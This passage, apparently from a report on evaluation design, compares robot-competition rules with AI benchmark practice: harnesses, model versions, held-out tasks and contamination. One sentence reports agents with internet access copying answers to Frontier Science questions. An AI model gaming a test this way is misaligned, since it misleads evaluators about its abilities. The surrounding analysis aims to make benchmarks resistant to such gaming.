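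BotBrawl's *Sumo Competition Event Rule Set* defines shufflers and walkers by their movement as well as their parts, and gives them different weight bonuses. In the league's larger class, a wheeled robot can weigh 150 pounds, a shuffler 225 and a walker 300. A shuffler moves forward continually as its motors rotate continually. A walker has several actuators that work intermittently, and it must change their timing or order to go backwards. An inspector could check this by reversing the motors, since a shuffler would back up. The test is also close to what makes walking hard, which is coordinating several legs. Each definition includes named examples, and Son of Whyachi is listed as a shuffler.

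The Norwalk Havoc Robot League's (NHRL) *Bot Design Rules* (2022) instead defined only ordinary movement, roughly as movement on parts that roll along the floor, and gave a weight bonus to robots that moved any other way. The rules also refused the bonus to robots that rest on unpowered wheels or ball bearings, whereas BattleBots had let a walker put up to half its weight on them. The bonus was 50% in the 30-pound and 12-pound classes (15 and 6 pounds) and 67% in the 3-pound class (2 pounds).

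Under NHRL's definition, a shuffler earns as much extra weight as a true walker, which needs more complicated controls, so few builders would bother with a walker. That may not matter to a league that tells builders it would rather see interesting robots fight than disqualify them, but the same rule would not suit organisers who wanted to encourage research on legs. The league has since changed its rulebook substantially (NHRL, 2025), so these figures apply to 2022.

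For Series 8 and 9, Robot Wars tightened its definition of a walker and reduced the extra weight walkers were allowed. It required legs with at least two degrees of freedom, so that they could, for example, lift as well as swing, and cut the walkers' limit to 135 kg, only 25 kg above the limit for wheeled robots. The show raised the limit to 145 kg for Series 10 to attract more walkers, but no traditional walker appeared. Walkers had never been common or successful, however. Only fourteen traditional ones appeared across all the televised versions, and two of them got past the first round in the main British series.

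Other organisers have also chosen different bonuses. SPARC (2019), a standard rule set for robot combat, doubles the weight limit for robots without wheels and allows a 50% bonus for shufflers. RoboGames doubles the limit for walkers and gives shufflers no bonus.

| Rules | Bonus for shufflers | Bonus for walkers |
|---|---|---|
| BattleBots, March 2001 | 50% | 50% |
| Robot Wars, Series 8 and 9 | 9% | 23% |
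| SPARC, 2019 | possibly 50% | 100% |
| NHRL, 2022 | 50% to 67% | 50% to 67% |
| BotBrawl | 50% | 100% |
| RoboGames | none | 100% |

BotBrawl's approach looks the most robust of these. Its test of movement also covers mechanisms that nobody has built yet, and the middle category gives shufflers a legitimate place to enter. With grading, a builder gains 75 pounds by crossing each line instead of 150 by crossing a single one. But BotBrawl's robots push each other off a ten-foot platform, and builders competing for a television title would probably test the definitions harder.

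The same rules must also cover groups of robots that enter as one. BotBrawl gives a group the smallest allowance that any of its members qualifies for, so a walker paired with a wheeled robot gets no bonus. NHRL required only the heaviest robot in the group to be non-wheeled. NHRL's rule is easier to exploit because a builder can get the walking bonus and still use wheeled helpers.

### Robots with a person at the controls

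A robot steered by a person hasn't shown that it can navigate on its own. At Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, operators had to guide the machines throughout the race, and only six teams finished (China Today, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*, 2026). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took about 2 hours 40 minutes (Beijing government, *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing*, 2025).

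Organisers could ban remote control, but they might lose much of the field. *Inaugural World Humanoid Robot Games step into the spotlight* (Oitzman, 2025) makes this point about the Games held in Beijing in August 2025. The organisers there let remote-controlled and autonomous robots race together and multiplied the autonomous robots' times by 0.8.

This weighting changed the winner of the 100 metres. *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (Yu, 2025) lists times of 22.08 and 24.53 seconds for two remote-controlled Unitree robots, and 21.50 for the autonomous Tiangong Ultra, which took the gold. But Oitzman reports that the winner physically finished third, so 21.50 must be its weighted time. Dividing by 0.8 gives an unweighted time of about 26.9 seconds.

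At the 2026 half-marathon, the organisers penalised remote control instead. They multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 and left those of autonomous robots unchanged, according to CGTN (2026). A remote-controlled robot from Honor, a Chinese device maker, crossed the line first in 48:19, but the penalty raised its time to about 57:59. An autonomous Honor robot won in 50:26, more than seven and a half minutes ahead of that adjusted time. Two other autonomous Honor robots took about 51 and 53 minutes, according to WYSU (2026), so the remote-controlled robot placed fourth at best.

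| Race | Control | Clock time | Coefficient | Weighted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, 2025 | Autonomous | about 26.9 s (calculated) | 0.8 | 21.50 s |
| 100 m, 2025 | Remote | 22.08 s | 1.0 | 22.08 s |
| Half-marathon, 2026 | Autonomous | 50:26 | 1.0 | 50:26 |
| Half-marathon, 2026 | Remote | 48:19 | 1.2 | about 57:59 (calculated) |

In the half-marathon, any penalty above about 4.4% would have produced the same champion. The sprint was much closer. Multiplying autonomous times by 0.8 has the same effect on the ranking as adding 25% to the remote-controlled ones. With the half-marathon's 20% penalty, the faster Unitree robot would have won with 26.50 seconds against Tiangong Ultra's 26.88. The gold medal therefore depended on whether the organisers valued autonomy at 20% or 25%, and they cannot determine from race results which is right.

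The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* describes the 1.2 coefficient as a way to encourage autonomy. About 40% of the robots navigated autonomously in 2026, while most had needed guidance a year earlier. The coefficient may have helped, but the robots also improved enormously that year, so it is hard to judge how much of the change it caused.

A weighted time can also be reported later as if it were a clock time. In *解码机器人赛跑* (2026), the newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News) compared the new best of 9.32 seconds for the 100 metres at the 2026 Games with 21.50 seconds at the first Games the year before. The 21.50 was a weighted time, and the clock had shown about 26.9. Organisers can avoid this confusion by publishing the clock time and the type of control next to the weighted result.

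A robot can also count as autonomous after getting a good deal of human help. The 2026 half-marathon champion crashed into a barricade near the end and fell, and people helped it up, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The 1980 micromouse organisers added two minutes when a handler touched a mouse, but the half-marathon's coefficient is based on who steers, so it doesn't account for this kind of help.

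At the 2026 Games, the organisers required full autonomy after the start in all track events except the obstacle races. An operator still started each robot when the gun fired. According to 新京报, the robots also carried a pre-made three-dimensional map of the arena and used it to locate themselves to within centimetres. Most of the autonomous robots in 2025 had followed the white lane lines with a camera and often drifted off course. The robots ran much more reliably with the map, but it moved part of the navigation to the days before the race, as human route planning did in the DARPA desert races. Whether the map should count as help depends on whether the organisers want to test how a robot runs or how it copes with a place it hasn't seen.

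### One robot for every event

Organisers can also discourage special-purpose machines without defining them. HuroCup does this by adding up each robot's scores across all events. Anderson, Baltes and Tu (2009), in *Improving robotics competitions for real-world evaluation of AI*, proposed such combined scoring as a remedy for entries that exploit particular rules.

HuroCup began in 2002 with a plan for humanoid football. Anderson and colleagues recall that teams quickly developed a walk and a kick that worked well on the flat hardwood floor. The remaining problem was locating the robot, the ball and the other players, which is much the same for a robot on wheels. The committee therefore chose events around the difficulties of a humanoid body, such as balancing and planning complex movements. In the sprint, a robot goes three metres forwards and then backwards, so it needs two gaits. In another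 event, it carries more and more weight across uneven steps. It must do all this without human help and with all its sensors and computing on board.

Suppose the heavy throwing motor would gain a team four points in basketball but lose it one point in each of five events that depend on balance. The team would leave the motor out because using it would lower the total score by one point. The extra hardware also takes up preparation time needed for the other events.

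RoboCup Rescue had no such protection when its organisers replaced the flat floor of the simplest arena with angled panels. Anderson and colleagues say this encouraged teams to build specifically for that floor. A team could stay in that arena and ignore the others, so it could compete with a robot built only for angled panels.

Adding up scores still lets a team make up for a bad result in one event with good results in others. Organisers who consider every skill essential could set a minimum score for each event. Teams also know the eight events in advance, so they can build a machine that does only those. Such a machine is still much broader than one built for a single event, but it takes more work to prepare, which may keep smaller teams away.

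### The harness as part of the entrant

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said his company had used a remote control to bring out its robot's full potential, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'*. AI developers make a similar argument for choosing their own harness.

OpenAI did so in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor score to the official harness, in which OpenAI changed two settings. One let the model keep its reasoning from one request to the next. The other, called compaction, condensed a long history so that the model could keep working from it. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all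 six levels with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but forgetting earlier reasoning is a handicap in a game where the player has to work out the rules.

The ARC Prize Foundation now reports results from two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the "provider adapter", the model also keeps its internal reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and the harness uses compaction. GPT-6 Astra scored up to 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

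The gap remained with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model reached 100% with the adapter, which no model had done before, and 70.3% with the standard harness. The gap was even wider for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model and reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
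| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A standard harness gives every model the same conditions, so a reader can compare developers. If each developer supplies its own adapter, a difference between two scores may come from the adapters. The standard harness also separates the models better at present. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking at around 80%, about 10 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 30 ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With adapters, the OpenAI and Google models are only 2.5 points apart, because both are close to the maximum.

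But the same conditions can affect models unequally. The standard harness lowered Gemini 4 Argon's score by about 48 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by about 30. It favours models that write themselves good notes, a useful skill but only part of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure. It was also more expensive for GPT-6 Astra, whose standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098, compared with $17,332 for its adapted run. A customer would have good reason to use the adapter, and an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to try it too.

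The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the case against the higher number. No harness solves a game by itself, and GPT-6 Astra had already scored 62.7% in the foundation's own harness. In March, the leading systems had scored below 1% on the same benchmark. Both of Astra's scores measure the model and harness together, as Terminal-Bench scores do.

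The fairest solution is to publish both scores, as the foundation did in the first sentence of its summary. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% in its opening paragraph. Comparing that number with another developer's standard score would be like comparing a human-driven robot with an autonomous one without a coefficient to adjust for the difference.

Organisers also need to define "adapter", or developers will be able to qualify for that category with little effort. OpenAI's two settings help with any long task, and customers can turn them on. A harness with hints about how ARC games usually work would be different, even if its developer also called it an adapter. An organiser could require developers to use the same harness on several unrelated benchmarks, much as HuroCup requires teams to use the same robot in every event. Hints about ARC games would be useless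 on the other benchmarks and might even lower scores there.

### Which version of the model

A model's name doesn't fully identify the entrant either. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% in the standard harness at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, so a score means little without the effort setting. Developers may also have many versions of a model, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4. Unless organisers require the tested version to be the released one, the leaderboard may list a model that the public can't use.

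Robot combat has a workable rule for how much an entrant can change. Under NHRL's 2022 rules, a team could bring spare robots if they were as close as possible to exact copies. It could also swap parts to suit an opponent, provided that no more than half the robot's weight changed and the robot didn't gain or lose the movement bonus. An AI leaderboard could require the tested and public versions of a model to use the same weights, settings and harness, and list any differences beside the score. Without access to the weights, though, an organiser would have to rely on the developer's word or compare the two versions' answers.

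The ARC Prize contests on Kaggle rank whole systems, so they don't have to decide what counts as one entrant. Entrants may combine whatever they like as long as it runs offline within a limit on hardware and time, rather like a weight class. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters and had to be pruned and compressed to fit the permitted hardware. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several agents wrote and tested programs separately, and another component revised their answers. One ARC-AGI-3 submission replaced the model's weights with a differently trained set after six of the nine hours.

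Swapping the model during a test was part of the design here, though it would make a leaderboard for models meaningless. The best submissions on the public leaderboards scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these results to many complementary choices in design, inference and training, not to any single component. The scores therefore show what a good team can do with limited hardware, but they are weak evidence of how Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would perform when someone else uses it.

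Some entrants are useful only for the test. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It learned from the benchmark's puzzles, including the worked examples in the evaluation set but not the hidden answers. It scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles of the first ARC benchmark, ahead of many large language models, and 7% on the second. Part of that drop is due to harder puzzles, since other systems also scored lower on the second benchmark.

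Vakde wanted to find out how much a model can learn from very few examples, and a model that knows nothing else is ideal for that. Its 44% score would mislead only people who took it as a sign of general ability. A version of HuroCup for language models would add a second event, such as answering a question in English, in which Vakde's model would score zero.

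## Tasks kept secret until the test

A builder who knows the exact task can prepare for that task and nothing else. The warehouse teams did this with their wide claws, and Vakde did it with a small model for the ARC puzzles. Organisers can make such narrow preparation harder by using held-out tasks, which they keep from entrants and out of training data until the test. They can't hide everything, because a builder has to know whether to build a car or a walking robot. So they must decide which details to withhold, from whom and for how long. DARPA, the US military's research agency, made different choices in each of four contests between 2004 and 2021.

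### Two hours to plan a desert crossing

DARPA's Grand Challenge was a desert race for driverless vehicles. DARPA (2006) told Congress that in the first race, in March 2004, the best of 15 vehicles covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile route. For the second race, in October 2005, the agency closed the area to teams from July 29, and in August it told them the approximate location so they could arrange travel. Each team learned the exact route two hours before its start.

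The route came as a computer file of 2,935 GPS points, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. The points were about 72 metres apart on average over the 132-mile course. DARPA also set speeds, from 10 mph on dangerous stretches to 40 mph on a dry lake bed. Vehicles still had to stay on the road between points and avoid obstacles, but they didn't have to find their own way across the desert.

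Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team used the two hours for planning. For the 2004 race, it had mapped about 50,000 square miles around the race corridor, and software and human experts used the map to prepare a safe route. *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* (Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues, 2005) describes how, the next year, the team added detail to the path, set speeds, used its knowledge of the terrain and verified the result. This produced one route for each of the team's two vehicles, which finished second and third in about seven hours.

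DARPA required vehicles to be fully autonomous on the course, so planning beforehand broke no rule. Whether it was gaming depends on what the race was for. One of DARPA's goals was a vehicle that could cross rugged terrain at speeds and distances useful to an army, and an army would often have maps and time to study them. But finishing the race did not prove that these two vehicles could choose their own path and speed, because people had done that work beforehand. Gutierrez and colleagues wrote that robots did not yet complete such a drive without preplanning.

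Team Overbot (2005), a rival, argued six weeks before the second race that manual preplanning did not help much, since Carnegie Mellon's vehicle had used it in 2004 and still crashed three times in eight miles. It also reported that another entrant, Team DAD, privately admitted to doing little more than following the lines between DARPA's points as precisely as possible. This account is second-hand, but the shortcut is plausible because the points were so close together. The crashes show that planning can't make up for bad driving, but not how much it helps a vehicle that drives well. The 2005 race doesn't show this either, because both Red Team vehicles had planned routes.

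In DARPA's qualifying event, by contrast, teams got the 2.5-mile route in advance and had at least three tries at it. DARPA found that results on this known course correlated strongly with results in the race. But the secret race route probably discouraged teams from building for the qualifying course alone, since the $2 million prize depended on a route nobody had seen. The correlation therefore may not mean that secrecy made little difference to the ranking.

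### Five minutes in the city

For the Urban Challenge in November 2007, DARPA split the course information into two files. According to DARPA, the 11 finalists received the first, a map of the road network, on November 1, two days before the event. They received the second, which listed the checkpoints a vehicle had to visit and their order, only five minutes before that vehicle's launch. A team of experts couldn't plan a route across the network in that time, so the vehicle had to do it. Six of the 11 vehicles finished the course.

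The teams did not know their missions in advance, which DARPA said made this "a truly autonomous driving test". But they had two days with the map, enough time to study awkward junctions, and they had spent the qualifying event on the same former air base.

DARPA also made the test unpredictable by putting 30 cars with professional drivers on the course with the robots, so the same mission would have gone differently each time. A vehicle that replayed a recorded drive would have hit something even if its team had known the route well in advance. This kind of variation doesn't require secrecy, but it made the test less equal because no two vehicles met the same traffic.

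### A surprise task for robots with operators

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a contest for robots that could help after a disaster. In the 2015 finals, each robot had an hour for eight tasks, such as driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. One of the eight was a surprise. The rules, as reproduced by The Robot Report, said only that it would involve handling something and that teams would learn what it was the day before their run. According to Gizmag, DARPA included the surprise task to stop teams from pre-programming the whole course.

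On the first day, robots had to pull down a large switch. On the second, they had to move a plug from one socket to another half a metre away. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), a team's account of its own entry, reports that the team succeeded with the switch at the first attempt, despite having no copy to practise on. A day's notice gave the team enough time to change its plan and lengthen the fingers of the robot's left hand to grip the plug better, but the plug task still took several attempts.

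Human operators deserve most of the credit for handling the surprise. NimbRo's operator moved the robot's hand to the switch by remote control, and the team says that having several operators let it react easily to unforeseen events. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), which traces the history of the runner-up's software, reports that the team's robot performed the 2015 tasks under "scrupulous direct teleoperation". An operator already knows what a plug is and where it goes. The surprise task did prevent teams from recording the movements weeks ahead, and it was a good test of whether a robot and its crew could cope with something unfamiliar, though not of whether the robot could do so alone.

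Changing the surprise overnight also made the two days unequal. *NimbRo Rescue* estimates from video how long each of the top five teams spent on the task in its better run. Three teams had their better run on the first day and took between 72 and 311 seconds for the switch. The other two had theirs on the second day and took 342 and 435 seconds for the plug. These are rough figures for different robots, and the paper warns against comparing them. But total time broke ties on points, so a few extra minutes could have lowered a team's ranking.

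DARPA kept the rules uncertain as well as the surprise task. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* complained that the agency had reserved the right to keep the rules secret and change them until the end, and that only one of the eight tasks it first proposed survived intact. For example, the robots no longer had to climb into the car, because teams could place them there before the clock started. Secret rules are worse than secret tasks in that they leave builders guessing what to build and let organisers lower the difficulty without outsiders noticing. For its current Triage Challenge, DARPA (2026) intends to release draft rules at least nine months before each event and final rules at least three months before.

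### An unseen course underground

The Subterranean Challenge ended in September 2021 with a search of an underground course in Louisville, Kentucky. Robots had to find objects such as backpacks and phones, identify them and report their positions to within five metres. DARPA disclosed the kinds of object in its *SubT Finals Artifacts Specification*, including a helmet, a rope and a gas source, but kept the course layout and the objects' locations secret.

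Keeping the course secret took a lot of work. DARPA's *Final Event Operations Guide* (2021) barred teams from visiting the cavern before the event or contacting its owners with questions. Eight teams then ran the same course in turn on a single day, so later teams could have learned from earlier ones. To prevent this, DARPA kept the crews of the first four teams in a separate building after their runs. At 4 p.m. it let them out and brought in the crews of the last two teams, making sure the groups didn't meet. Crews in isolation had no phones and could reach their computers only by cable. Staff monitored the radio spectrum and could disqualify a team for transmitting.

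The winner found 23 of the 40 objects, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022). DARPA also held a virtual contest, in which it ran teams' software on simulated courses it had not released. This method is safer than sequestering people, because nobody can adjust a program after handing it in. The virtual contest is also the closest of DARPA's arrangements to a well-run AI test.

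| Contest | What teams knew well ahead | What DARPA withheld | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | Kind of terrain and vehicle | Exact route | 2 hours |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Traffic rules, then the map for two days | Checkpoints and their order | 5 minutes |
| Robotics Challenge, 2015 | The other seven tasks | Surprise task | 1 day |
| Subterranean Challenge, 2021 | Kinds of object | Final course and positions of objects | None |

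Giving less notice doesn't always make a test better. Five minutes' notice suited the Urban Challenge because DARPA wanted the vehicle to plan the route. It would not have helped in the Robotics Challenge, where the operators could still have worked out what to do with the plug.

Secrecy also makes results less reliable, since organisers can use an unseen course only once or twice. A single one-hour run decided the Subterranean Challenge. The Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for remotely operated robots, had a similar weakness. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024) questions the validity and reliability of its finals, because teams first met the course conditions a day before and had only two runs. A failed task ended a run. One team lost five points in its second run because of a software or network fault.

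### New instances, new types and new conditions

A held-out task can be new in different ways, and each blocks a different shortcut. The mildest change is a new instance of a known task, such as another route, cavern or maze. This stops a machine from succeeding with a recorded sequence of movements or a memorised answer, but not with a general trick or a design built for the whole family of tasks. The wall-following mouse would still have solved a new maze every day, as long as the exit stayed on the outer wall.

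Teams also can't build a special-purpose machine for a type of task they haven't heard of. At the World Robot Summit in 2018, robots had to assemble a belt drive and then a variant of it with surprise parts. *Robots Assembling Machines* (2019) explains that teams got the specifications the day before and the parts two hours before. At the highest difficulty, a chain replaced the belt and sprockets replaced the pulleys, which required completely different handling. The robots had to build the original drive in the same trial, so a team couldn't just convert its machine to the new parts overnight.

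A new type of task is a stronger test than a new route, but luck plays a larger part, because a gripper that suits belts may or may not happen to suit chains. If the task is too far from anything the entrants can do, it can also produce a floor effect, where most teams score near zero. The Summit dealt with that by offering four levels of difficulty, depending on a team's earlier scores.

New conditions change a task's surroundings but not the task itself, which defeats fine-tuning to the practice setup. They often arise unplanned. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected teams' own explanations of what went wrong in 2015. Several teams had practised in replicas of the course. The winning team, KAIST, still had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot struggled with differences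 in friction. A third fell coming off the rough terrain after misjudging the ground's height by four centimetres. In an earlier DARPA project, the researchers had seen behaviours that worked perfectly in their laboratories fail on an "identical" setup at the test site.

Organisers can learn a good deal even from a public task if they vary a few details. Fitting a drill bit a centimetre longer takes little effort and shows whether a robot can drill or can only repeat one practised motion. The variations should be ones a user would expect the machine to handle, otherwise the test will measure luck.

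Some tests need no secrecy. NIST publishes standard tests for robots and their remote operators, and says they are "not intended to surprise anybody" and should be practised. A typical measure is whether the robot can complete ten repetitions in a row. If a fire brigade wants to know whether a robot can reliably open a certain kind of door, it wants the makers to practise on that door. Secrecy matters when the task in the test stands for many others that were left out.

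This carries over fairly directly to language models. A mathematics problem with different numbers is a new instance, while the first set of games without instructions was a new type of task. Putting the same task in an unfamiliar harness changes the conditions and can lower a score considerably, as it did on Terminal-Bench.

### How secret tasks reach AI developers

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test tasks or answers. It often happens by accident, because developers train on text from across the internet, where people post benchmark questions. Some benchmark makers put a unique string of characters in every file so that developers can filter the files out, but this works only if developers look for the string and nobody has copied a question without it.

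DARPA had to keep its course secret from eight teams for one day. New models take a benchmark for years, and each is in the position of a team that runs last, so the tasks have to stay secret for as long as anyone relies on the scores.

Testing a model can also reveal the tasks. Most leading models run on their developer's computers, so an evaluator has to send each question there. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore keeps three tiers of tasks for its puzzle benchmarks:

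- Public tasks are for practice, and anyone may train on them.
- Semi-private tasks are unpublished, but the foundation uses them to test commercial models through the developers' interfaces, so outside companies could in principle have kept copies.
- Private tasks are for the Kaggle contests, where entries run offline on the organisers' terms and no question leaves the machine.

The name "semi-private" is accurate, because a developer may promise not to store the questions, but an outsider can't easily check. Sculley and colleagues would treat such tasks as leaked from the first use. That seems too strict for most purposes, because a question without its answer is much less useful for training, and a developer that broke its promise would risk a scandal. But the risk of a leak rises with each test and with the value of a high score. The fully private tier avoids this risk but leaves out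 the strongest models, because their developers won't hand over the weights.

Private tasks can also leak through the people who write, check or pay for them. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, for example, led to a dispute in January 2025, mainly because competitors had no such access and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But a developer can benefit from access without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

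The later scores didn't settle whether contamination had inflated OpenAI's result. Epoch AI's own test of the released o3 in April 2025 gave about 10%, against the 25% that OpenAI had announced. But the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested, the two sets of problems differed, and OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing time. Any of these could explain a large gap without contamination.

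Withholding the solutions to 50 problems was a reasonable remedy because each problem takes an expert hours or days to solve, and a developer with only the questions would have to repeat that work. The same remedy would be weak for school arithmetic. It also becomes less effective over time, since a developer can eventually use its own stronger model to solve the problems.

Another approach is to use tasks created after the model's training has ended, so that nobody has to keep them secret during training. A new mathematics olympiad or a recent bug report can supply them ready-made. However, evaluators need to know when training really ended, because a developer may keep training a model after the cutoff it announces. A new problem may also closely resemble an old one. Evaluators have to replace the tasks for later models, which may have been trained on them. Results from different months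 then come from different questions, which makes it harder to tell whether models are improving or the questions are getting easier.

An agent with internet access can defeat both methods even if its training data isn't contaminated. It can look up the answer to a question that appeared after its training, as agents did when they copied answers to the Frontier Science questions. An evaluator has to block the relevant pages, read the transcripts or use questions whose answers nobody has published. Turning off the internet is simpler, but it doesn't suit tests like AISI's that imitate a human attacker.

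A program can generate new tasks for every run, for instance by filling new names and numbers into a template. This supplies as many tasks as evaluators need, but they must keep the generator secret. A developer who has it, or can guess how it works from a few examples, can make millions of training tasks in the same style. A model trained on them may learn the template and do badly on a question phrased differently. To check for this, evaluators can withhold some templates, along with all the tasks made from them, and test the model on those tasks.

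### How large a gap is evidence?

The usual check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on public and private tasks. A model that has memorised public answers should do worse on the private ones. But small private sets make this comparison very noisy.

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on average, and a benchmark has 500 public and 100 private questions of equal difficulty. If each set is a random sample, the standard error of the difference between the two scores, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance, is:

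√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = √(0.00042 + 0.0021) ≈ 0.05

That is a gap of 5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 10 points in either direction only one time in 20, so a 5-point gap is weak evidence of contamination. It is also weak evidence against contamination, because if memorised answers had added 5 points to the public score, a 10-point threshold would detect this only about one time in six.

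More public questions would hardly help, because five sixths of the uncertainty comes from the private set. The organisers would need about 1,000 private questions to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, low enough for a 5-point gap to stand out. Running the same 100 questions several times reduces the noise from the model's inconsistency, but not the noise from the choice of questions. FrontierMath's sample of 50 problems with withheld solutions is even smaller. For a model that solves 25% of the problems, the difference between its scores on those 50 and on 250 others has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

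The calculation also assumes that the two sets are equally hard, which is difficult to arrange. In an early attempt, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,200 new problems, written by people to match GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics questions, in features such as the number of steps and how often humans solve them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little drop. The gap tended to be larger for models that were better at predicting the text of the old questions, a pattern that a difference in difficulty wouldn't explain.

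SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that the data company Scale AI released in 2025, shows that even a larger gap can be hard to interpret. It has 731 public tasks from open-source projects and 276 from companies' private code. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the private ones. This 8-point gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but commercial code may be harder to work with. Scale AI also held back 858 tasks from other open-source projects, which are a closer match for the public ones. However, a model may have trained on those projects' code, including the repair that a task asks for, without ever seeing the task. That could raise its score on the held-back tasks and shrink the gap.

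Evaluators can try to separate difficulty from contamination by running a second model that can't have seen the public tasks, perhaps because its training ended before they came out. If that model shows the same gap, the private tasks are probably harder. If only the newer model shows it, contamination becomes more likely. Evaluators can also give a model the beginning of a public question and check whether it produces the rest word for word. If it does, that is strong evidence that the model has seen the question, though not that this raised its score. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the question, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

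### Mistakes nobody can see

Outsiders can't find errors in tasks they aren't allowed to read. The audits that found broken tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the do-nothing loophole in τ-bench were possible because the tasks were open. If those benchmarks had been secret, readers would have blamed the model for failing broken tasks and mistaken points scored through the do-nothing loophole for skill. A secret benchmark can easily have as many mistakes as a public one, and its makers may be slower than others to suspect them.

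Robot teams are partly protected against faulty tests because they are present when the tests are run. In the first run at the 2015 Robotics Challenge, NimbRo's operators noticed while cutting a wall that the organisers had not assembled the cutting tool correctly. Officials paused the run, replaced the tool and gave back the lost time. An AI developer who receives only a score cannot raise that kind of objection. An evaluator could at least show the developer a few transcripts of failed attempts in confidence, though each one would reveal a task.

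The day after the Subterranean final, when secrecy no longer mattered, DARPA let teams walk through the course. They could also bring their robots back for further tests over the following days. Benchmark organisers could similarly publish each set of tasks when they retire it, along with the graders and the models' transcripts. Researchers would then find the mistakes, if rather late, and the organisers could correct the old scores. Before the test, the organisers can also publish a cryptographic hash of the tasks, which is a short code computed from the files. After the release, anyone can recompute the hash to check that nobody changed the tasks.

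Replacing tasks regularly is expensive when experts have to write them, and it means that this year's scores can't be compared directly with last year's. Running a few older models on the new tasks partly solves this problem, since any change in their scores must come from the tasks or the setup.

For tasks still in use, organisers can show a random sample to the public and keep the rest secret. If reviewers find serious errors in 5 of 100 published tasks, the error rate in the whole pool is probably between 1% and 10%. The sample has to be random, because organisers who choose which tasks to show will tend to choose good ones. Organisers can also let independent reviewers read the secret tasks under a confidentiality agreement. More reviewers will find more mistakes, but each one could leak the answers. A reviewer with no stake in any model's score is therefore more useful than several who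 work for developers.

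## Repeated attempts and selective reporting

An entrant who can retry a secret task has learned something about it from the first attempt, or at least gets another chance to be lucky. The number of attempts is therefore part of the task, and so is the rule for combining several results into one score. Organisers can count the first result, the best, the average or an unbroken run of successes, and the same machines may rank differently under each rule.

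### Fifteen minutes in the maze

The 1980 London micromouse finals separated first runs from practised ones. Caplinger lists a "best first run" category, which a mouse could win by choosing well in an unfamiliar maze, and a "best learning" category, which it could win by remembering the maze. No mouse reached the centre after its learning period, so there were no results to compare in the learning category.

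The next year, the organisers merged the two. Billingsley's 1981 rules let a mouse make as many runs as it could in 15 minutes and counted only the shortest successful one. Caplinger expected this to reduce luck, because even a mouse with little intelligence could try different paths. For example, a mouse with a 25% chance of finding a good path on any one run has a 76% chance of finding one at least once in five runs.

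But the shortest time doesn't show how a mouse did in a maze it had never seen. A mouse that reaches the centre in 40 seconds on its first attempt ties with one that wanders for ten minutes and then takes 40 seconds. Caplinger thought that choosing a path through a new maze took skill and that separate first-run times were a way to recognise it, but he didn't know whether the organisers would keep them.

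The 1981 rules also limited restarts. Handlers needed the judges' permission to abandon a run, and a wrong turn wasn't a good enough reason. Otherwise a handler, who could see the whole maze, could have restarted the mouse until it guessed right. The judges could add a time penalty for a restart, and the clock kept running during repairs.

### The price of a wrong report

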